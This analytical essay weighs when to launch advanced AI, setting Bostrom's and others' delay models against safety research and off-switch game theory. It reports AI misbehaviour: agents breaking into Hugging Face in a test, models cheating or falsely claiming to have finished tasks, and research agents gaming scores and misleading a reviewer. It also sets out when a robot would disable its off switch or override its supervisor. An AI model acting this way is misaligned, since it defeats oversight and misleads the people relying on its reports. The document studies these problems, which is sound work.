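Russell wants developers to wait until they can show control, so the more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. Suppose that a launch today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that 0.76 per cent of people die each year from other causes. Someone alive now has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch. If the launch comes a year later, 99.24 per cent of people live to see it, so the new risk *p* has to satisfy

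0.9924 × (1 − *p*) > 0.80.

That requires *p* to be below 19.4 per cent. A year's delay therefore benefits existing people on balance if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, or 3 per cent of the original risk. This is a modest requirement if safety research is making steady progress, but it can't be met if researchers can learn nothing useful until the system exists.

The higher the starting risk, the less a year's delay has to reduce it to be worthwhile, because fewer people would survive an early launch to benefit from it. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, the required reduction is less than 0.4 percentage points.

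Bostrom's model makes delay look about three times as deadly as it is. He assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, because at that constant rate people have an average of 40 years left. That would mean about 200 million deaths next year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day gives 62 million. Most people have a low chance of dying this year and a much higher one in old age, so a constant rate that matches the average years left greatly overstates deaths in the near future. The error matters most for short delays, which are the ones he mostly recommends.

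He calculates the best time to launch as

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. With a 20 per cent risk and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. With 0.76 per cent in place of 2.5, it gives about eleven years, or slightly less once one allows for the ageing of people now alive.

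One of Bostrom's findings still holds after this correction. The longest delays make sense when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because fast work is soon finished and slow work isn't worth waiting for.

The table shows how fast the risk must be falling from an initial 20 per cent for a delay to be worthwhile. The first two rows use the simple count of survivors, and the others use Bostrom's formulas with his death rate.

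| Assumptions | Fall needed, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 0.76 per cent of people die each year | 0.6 |
| As above, but other medical progress has halved the death rate | 0.3 |
| Bostrom's 2.5 per cent, and 1,400 years of life after success | 1.9 |
| As above, but only 60 years of life after success | 0.3 |
| 2.5 per cent, 1,400 years, and future years discounted by 3 per cent a year | 1.3 |
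| As above, and life after success is twice as good | 2.9 |

Discounting means giving less weight to years of life that are further in the future. By itself it favours waiting, because most of the benefit is centuries away. But if life after AGI would be much better, someone who discounts wants that improvement sooner. None of the rows includes people not yet born or the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, causes a catastrophe during the wait.

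### Build quickly, then pause

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before AGI exists from any deliberate pause between its arrival and its deployment. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, so he assumes moderate progress on safety. Once they have it, they can study it in confinement and use it to help with the research, so he assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown.

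A year of waiting leads to about the same number of deaths whenever it comes, so the best time to wait is when waiting improves safety the most. On these assumptions, that is just after AGI arrives. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in some it is better to speed up the earlier work so that AGI arrives sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

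The advice follows almost directly from the assumed rates of progress, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, and that nothing can go wrong during the pause, while researchers probe an AGI in a laboratory. That is hard to accept after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Russell wants the proof before anyone builds the dangerous system, whereas Bostrom would build it partly to get the proof.

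The pause also requires a developer that can stop without being overtaken. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome kind of pause would be a front-runner using up its own lead, but he estimates that any current lead is only a few months.

Another of his extensions comes closer to Russell's proposal. In it, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, and seven levels of risk from 1 to 99 per cent are equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. The best policy is to keep working until the results are good enough to launch, without fixing a date in advance.

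This is a kind of conditional prohibition, but with a much weaker test than Russell has in mind. A system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Bostrom says that allowing AGI only once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than banning it outright, but that regulators could struggle to specify sensible criteria precisely enough. Russell has admitted much the same difficulty.

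Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including by becoming a permanent ban. RBC-Ukraine's *Люди зможуть жити до 1400 років* reports that in the November interview he called the trade-off difficult because more time could make AI safer, but millions of people die in each year of delay. Some readers still think he favors haste. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

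### Whose lives count

People's interests in the timing of AGI differ greatly because some are much more likely than others to die while waiting. If the risk from AGI is 20 per cent, a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying this year is about 0.07 per cent, gains from a year's delay if it lowers that risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying this year gains only if the delay lowers it by at least 4.2 points.

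Bostrom accepts this, and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He concludes that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. He rejects the reply that people who reach about seventy have already had a full life and so the young should come first, partly because old people tend to value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

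Counting future generations makes a far bigger difference. Bostrom told Wired in 2026 that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as every earlier generation has. The interviewer, Steven Levy, objected that after an AI catastrophe nobody else would be born. Bostrom answered that he had been very concerned with that, but that his paper asks what is best for people alive today, according to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*.

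He had considered future people in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". If humanity could one day settle other star systems, every year of delay would waste resources that could have supported an enormous number of lives. But those resources would last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of them, while extinction would lose them all. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, the deaths during a year's wait, though terrible, hardly affect the calculation.

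Even then, waiting is risky if something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it when the risk from AI is comparatively low. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a more exact rule, which recommends waiting as long as the proportional yearly increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk from everything else. For example, if the AI risk is 20 per cent and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, delay is worthwhile when it reduces the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily AI risks of a few per cent could be worth taking, and notes that people who care only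 about their own survival should accept higher risks.

Bostrom's two papers give different answers because they count different people. The 2003 paper already noted that someone concerned only with existing people has more reason to hurry. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned to include the impersonal perspective but left it out to avoid making the text even longer. In a comment under that version, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes of the person-affecting stance that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". It would therefore be wrong to quote the 97 per cent as his considered view of how much risk the world should take.

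Governments rarely give much weight to people in distant millennia, or even to foreigners. One can still defend the narrower view on that ground, but it is a poor reason to let governments risk extinction.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of AI against economic growth instead of medical benefits. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, extra consumption soon adds very little, and wellbeing cannot rise above a certain ceiling however rich people become.

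Suppose that AI produces growth of 10 per cent a year with a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, and that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from additional goods. The planner should stop using AI when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

With γ at 1, the planner stops after 40 years. If humanity survived, people would then be about 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction by that point would be 33 per cent. With γ at 2, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Economists disagree about the right value of γ, so this kind of model can justify either a reckless policy or a fairly cautious one.

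Longer lives raise the acceptable risk again. With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7 on the same scale, so the largest one-off risk worth taking for it is one in seven, about 14 per cent. If AI also doubled the time people had left, the limit would be 57 per cent. Extra years do not lose value in this calculation the way extra goods do, which also helps explain why Bostrom's break-even is so high.

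Small changes to these models can alter the advice. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's work to cases where a pause makes AI safer. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of optimal pause lengths. The code had found answers that were better than close alternatives but not the best overall, and the corrected version gives pauses longer than zero in some cases. Jones has since written about how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, according to his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). The planner in his earlier model could only run the AI or stop it.

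The simple version of Jones's model also assumes that stopping is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question that assumption, because a society that stops developing still has its existing dangerous technologies. Faster development can produce protective technologies sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people will pay more for safety, so risk may rise and then fall as wealth grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

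This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but a weaker one for hurrying towards AGI. The 2024 version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) concerns a "sector-neutral" acceleration, meaning one that does not favour one field over another. Speeding up AI alone could leave research on controlling it further behind. Moving faster shortens exposure to a danger that persists from year to year, such as a nuclear arsenal. But if most of the danger lies in launching superintelligence, launching it earlier does not reduce that danger.

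Wealth also does not reliably make people cautious. The companies now racing to build AGI have plenty of money. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, objected that fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology at any level of consumption.

### Whether narrower AI could do the job

Russell's condition would leave developers free to build weaker or more specialised systems. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who help lead the Future of Life Institute, argue that such tools could supply most of what people want from AI. Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes stopping short of systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a favourite example of the alternative. It earned its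 developers a share of a Nobel prize, and its task doesn't require power over people.

If they are right, only the deaths that superintelligence would prevent and the tools would not count against delay. Bostrom accepts the principle. He imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. It might then make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years, because five years at today's death rate plus 45 at a tenth of it would bring about as many deaths as nine and a half years do now. He varies most of his other assumptions but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

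Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. But medicines designed by a superintelligence would face the same trials, unless it could predict the results so well that regulators stopped requiring trials. In his main models, the death rate nevertheless drops to that of a 20-year-old on the day of a successful launch. Slow trials are a reason to expect smaller short-term health gains from both kinds of AI.

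The stronger doubt about Aguirre and Tegmark's proposal is that specialised tools may not be able to do enough. Knowing a protein's shape helps early in developing a drug, but researchers still have to choose the right target, find a molecule that works on it and check that the molecule isn't toxic. Ageing involves many such problems at once, and nobody has shown that a set of separate tools could solve them. The mathematical results that impressed Russell in 2026 came from general-purpose models.

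Developers could keep more of the benefit by using general models that fall just short of AGI, but Bostrom warns that these models could spread the ability to make biological weapons. He also thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

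## Whether control can be solved before more capable systems exist

Many people in the industry think Russell's control condition gets the order wrong, because safety researchers need the more capable system to find out how it fails and to test a remedy. If they are right, developers who obey the condition could never meet it. Bostrom's advice to build AGI quickly and then pause depends on the same belief.

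### Learning by building

OpenAI and Anthropic both published this argument as company strategy in early 2023, shortly before the open letter calling for a pause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from each, to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations. It said that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models". It also said that developers might have to slow down together at critical junctures, and that independent experts might need to review future systems before training began.

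Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for working on the most capable models:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right.
- Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only large models can supply convincing evidence of it.

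Anthropic admitted that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Both companies were also defending what they already wanted to do, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

The researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued directly against the pause letter in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and watch again. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would interrupt this process, in her view, because researchers could experiment only on models "which we can already align pretty well" (to align a model is to give it the aims its makers intend).

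Belrose's evidence comes from the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose says that MIRI has since admitted its efforts failed, and that most people now consider Russell's assistance games irrelevant to modern deep learning. This shows that theory without experiments went badly, but it is a poor guide to how a halt would go today, because researchers would have very capable models to experiment on.

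Belrose is also more optimistic than Russell about the loop. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which parents can't do with a child's brain. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates how to change each number to improve the model's score, then makes the change. She argues that if a model were secretly planning murder, this procedure would almost surely weaken the plan, because the plan wouldn't help the score.

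But the procedure responds only to what affects the score during training, so a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere gets the same score as a trustworthy one. Reading the numbers inside the model doesn't settle which kind it is, because nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

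### What existing models can still teach

OpenAI's argument for gradual release doesn't require releasing systems quickly. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a company that accepted this argument would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned everything they could, and only then release the next. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch Sydney the following February.

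How much a halt would hold back alignment research depends on when it comes. In 2023 Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. That is harder to say of recent models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites the developers' own tests on coding tasks that cannot be completed. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers can work on both problems without a stronger model.

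Belrose still has a point about the past. A researcher limited to GPT-4 would probably have learned little about the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. A halt in 2023 would have prevented the break-in, but researchers would not have learned from it. Current models may likewise reveal little about how the next generation would behave, so studying existing models should become less useful as researchers run out of easy discoveries.

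### The jump at the end of a halt

Another objection is that a halt could make the next systems more dangerous by creating an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that developers can exploit all at once. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers stop training more capable models, but manufacturers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms.
2. When the halt ends, a developer can immediately train a far stronger model than anyone could have trained when it began.
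3. Capability jumps towards the level it would have reached without the halt.
4. Nobody ever builds the intermediate models, so researchers lose the chance to find problems while they are still small.

Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Most proposed halts are shorter than that, and over a few years better algorithms matter more than better chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The table combines the two rates.

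| Length of halt | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 years | 2.3 times | 23 times | 52 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 181 times | 724 times |

The figures for longer halts are probably too high, because algorithm research needs large experiments and a halt would prevent many of them. Estimates of chip improvement also vary widely. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* supposes three new chip generations in three years, each four times better than the last, which would give a 64-fold gain, compared with 2.3-fold at Belrose's rate.

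These gains produce a jump only if developers can use them quickly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of progress, in which developers either catch up with an underlying trend as soon as the halt ends or resume at the old rate from where they stopped. Only catching up produces a jump. But if developers can catch up quickly, a leading company that pauses alone also loses little of its lead. The warnings of a violent jump and of a permanently lost lead therefore cannot both hold in full.

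History offers little guidance on overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none. A reader replied on AI Impacts' blog that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so stopping the research stops progress, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper even if AI research stopped.

Construction time would slow a jump somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, data centres that draw more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. The slowing effect would be smaller if companies kept building data centres during the halt to serve customers of existing models.

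A halt could also cover hardware. Belrose assumes it wouldn't, because chips have so many other uses. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit the computing power used in any training run, track AI chips and restrict research on algorithms. If governments then raised the limit in steps, developers could not use all the accumulated improvements at once. Belrose doubts that governments would end the halt in such an orderly way, because ending it would become a political fight.

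Even so, most of this shows only that a halt would achieve less than its supporters hope. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates that claim from the claim that a halt would do harm, which needs much more support. Suppose developers catch up completely after three years. They then have the capability they would have had without the halt, and safety researchers have had three years with the older models. The halt has done harm only if researchers would have learned more from the skipped intermediate models than they did from the older ones in that time.

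### When the next system is unlike the last

Learning by building also assumes that researchers will survive their mistakes. Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios, in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people, "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created". A method that relies on people checking a model's work could succeed with every model until one became better than the people checking it. They might then be unable to spot its mistakes, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

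Belrose quotes Yudkowsky's version of this worry, that "we have to get things right on the first sufficiently-critical try", and agrees that it would apply if capability rose suddenly. But she expects each system to be only modestly more powerful than the last, so developers can use well-tested models to help control new ones. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, expect the hardest problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from failure. They note that developers have yet to solve much easier problems, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards with prompts.

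This is a good argument against relying on trial and error, but it also weakens the case for some kinds of waiting. If researchers can learn little about strong systems from weak ones, extra years of experiments on weak systems won't help much. Researchers would have to spend the time on something else, such as designs they can prove safe or, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, raising human intelligence until people can solve the problem. Experiments during a halt are more useful the more closely the next system resembles present ones, but that resemblance would also make the next system less dangerous to build.

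### What restraint could buy

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, tries to combine restraint with experiments. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself. He thinks that safe development depends on three factors:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular development is.
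- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Restraint is useful mainly because it gives the other two time to improve. Carlsmith argues that researchers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, even if AI does most of the research. Some opponents of restraint admit that slowing down might, in realistic circumstances, be the only way for humanity to survive, and Carlsmith says their plan for those circumstances amounts to dying.

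He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough, over one long pause that ends when somebody solves the problem. Researchers would keep experimenting with real AI systems throughout, using AI to help. Developers would still need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It would have to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

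Carlsmith guesses that a large group of committed countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, because training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Better algorithms would gradually undermine the restriction by reducing the computing power needed. Ho and colleagues estimated that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith adds that algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI did the research.

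He thinks the early years would be the most valuable, since researchers would make the easiest discoveries then. He rejects the idea that people worried about AI should abandon technical work and campaign only for a ban. He expects that enhancing human brains would take more than a decade, longer than any restriction is likely to hold.

Carlsmith thus supports a conditional prohibition, but on easier terms than Russell's. He warns against demanding formal proof or near-total agreement before development resumes, because waiting has its own dangers. His "few years" is as much a political judgement as a technical one. That would be enough time only if safety research moved quickly, and he thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to do it alone.

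### AI systems as safety researchers

The best evidence that AI can speed up this research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, whose strategy the result favours. The team chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes (sycophancy), and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks).

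For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, described the method before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could study one another's results before trying again. They were not allowed to train the model to copy a stronger one.

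The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model resists 60 per cent of jailbreaks before retraining and 80 per cent afterwards, the method scores one half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the result of only one test. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

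For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's result on a further test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, their methods did not generalise in this way. The improvements were only partial. On sycophancy, for instance, the complete set-up closed 23 per cent of the gap in one comparison and 29 per cent in another.

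Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 scored attempts. Because the scores were noisy, the highest one was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

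The difference in cost may matter more than whether agents or human researchers performed better. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a developer can afford to try far more ideas with agents. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

Another experiment more closely resembles the problem of controlling a more capable system. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general capability (158 against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 per cent. However, the two models were close in ability, the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5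 was trying to raise the same audit score that measured its success.

A monitoring program and a further review caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agents resubmitted a model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

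These results are encouraging for a halt at the present level of capability. Existing models can find remedies for known failures cheaply and within days, so safety research need not enter the "winter" that Belrose predicted. Opponents of a halt can answer that stopping in 2023 would have left researchers without Opus 4.8, and that a later model might be an even better researcher. This is a reason to expect benefits from the next model, but it doesn't show that anyone could control it.

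The results are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because for every failure in the study there was a test of whether a remedy worked. Nobody can safely put a superintelligent system in a position to seize power and see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that AI researchers could get this judgement badly wrong even if none of them tried to sabotage the work.

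One problem is how to combine evidence from different tests. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases, but if they have the same blind spot, all three will miss it once in ten. AI systems that do research are more likely to share blind spots than human researchers are if they are built from the same model and trained on the same data. Training also rewards them for work that human reviewers approve of, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook.

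Other sciences eventually correct such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea because of experiments and Einstein's theory. But a developer who wrongly concluded that a superintelligence was safe might discover the mistake only after deploying it. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, but Chen and colleagues accept that their own findings may not extend to research that is hard to check.

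They also admit that their agents can't work on failures that are too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for them. They suggest training a model to forecast the failures of each generation of AI from those of earlier generations, which could work only if new failures resemble earlier ones.

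## Judging a design that is meant to stay under control

Developers would depend less on testing a machine's behavior if its design gave it a reason to accept correction, or if they could prove in advance what it would do. Russell hopes that designs like these will eventually let developers meet the control condition.

### Machines that don't know what people want

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game formally. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want, and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does, asks for and forbids. Its reward is whatever the person actually values, so unlike the machines in the King Midas problem, it has no fixed and possibly mistaken objective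 to defend. It also doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own, so if somebody wants coffee in the morning, the machine should make them coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two paperclips would probably infer a clear preference and make 90 more, for a total of 47.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that they like both about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, though nobody programmed either behaviour.

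### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and that only the person can tell which. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

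0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If it waits, a faultless person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot gains 2 by waiting, the expected harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting.

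People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*.

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. A robot that expects more mistakes than that serves the person's own values better by ignoring the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

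The kind of mistake also matters. In this example, the robot has more reason to bypass an overcautious supervisor than a careless one. A supervisor who never blocks a good action is still worth consulting if they miss some of the bad ones, because each bad action they catch is a gain. But even a supervisor who catches every bad action is not worth consulting if they block more than 22 per cent of the good ones.

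### When the machine stops deferring

The more the robot learns about what people want, the less it gains by asking them. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 while the chance that the action is bad falls.

| Chance that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 7 | 9 | 18 per cent |
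| 1 per cent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2 per cent |

A machine that has learned almost everything it can about human preferences will defer to people only if they make almost no errors, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave its off switch alone when people are not fully rational.

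Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between being too certain to defer and too uncertain to be useful.

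Russell's supporters have two good replies. First, if the machine's judgment is better than people's, they are better off when it overrides their mistakes, though this is not control as most people understand it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this approach to shutdown is desirable or a flaw. Second, the table assumes modest losses. If a bad outcome meant a loss of 5 million instead of 20, a one-in-a-million chance of it would be enough to make the robot defer to someone who was wrong up to a third of the time, so a machine that weighted catastrophe properly would stay cautious for much longer.

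But people need an off switch most when the machine has the weights wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper supported by MIRI, shows how a single programming error can make an AI ignore human advice. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that gains 2 in half of all cases and loses 50 in the other half. A person who knows which case applies advises it. There is a 10 per cent chance that the AI's reward function contains a plus sign where there should be a minus. An AI with this fault calculates a gain of 54 instead of the loss of 50, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The resulting loss occurs in 5 per cent of games and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the maximum gain of 2 in any game.

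Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty AI has no more reason to obey it than to take the advice. If programmers hard-code the AI to obey the switch, the person can get 0.9 on average, but the loss returns if the AI can get around the switch. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small verified module, so that it still works when the rest of the system is wrong. The off-switch theorem requires the machine's beliefs about the reward to be right, which is a strong assumption for a safeguard against errors.

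A robot can stop deferring even when there has been no error. In the original game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses the same condition. Deference also depends on asking having no downside for the person. In the example above, the robot would act without asking if each interruption reduced the person's reward by more than 2.

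*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its example, an AI has code to delete a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

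| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an AI that perfectly shares the goals of a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking them.

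The obvious remedy is to share information, because an AI that can tell the person everything it has observed can always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, sometimes make the AI defer less. An AI that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer, and a superintelligence might come close to knowing that much.

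Russell himself lists further difficulties. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. A machine would also have to weigh many people's preferences against one another, including those of people who wish others harm. And because preferences change with experience, a machine might make its task easier by changing what people want, as Russell accuses recommender systems of doing.

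### From the game to a working assistant

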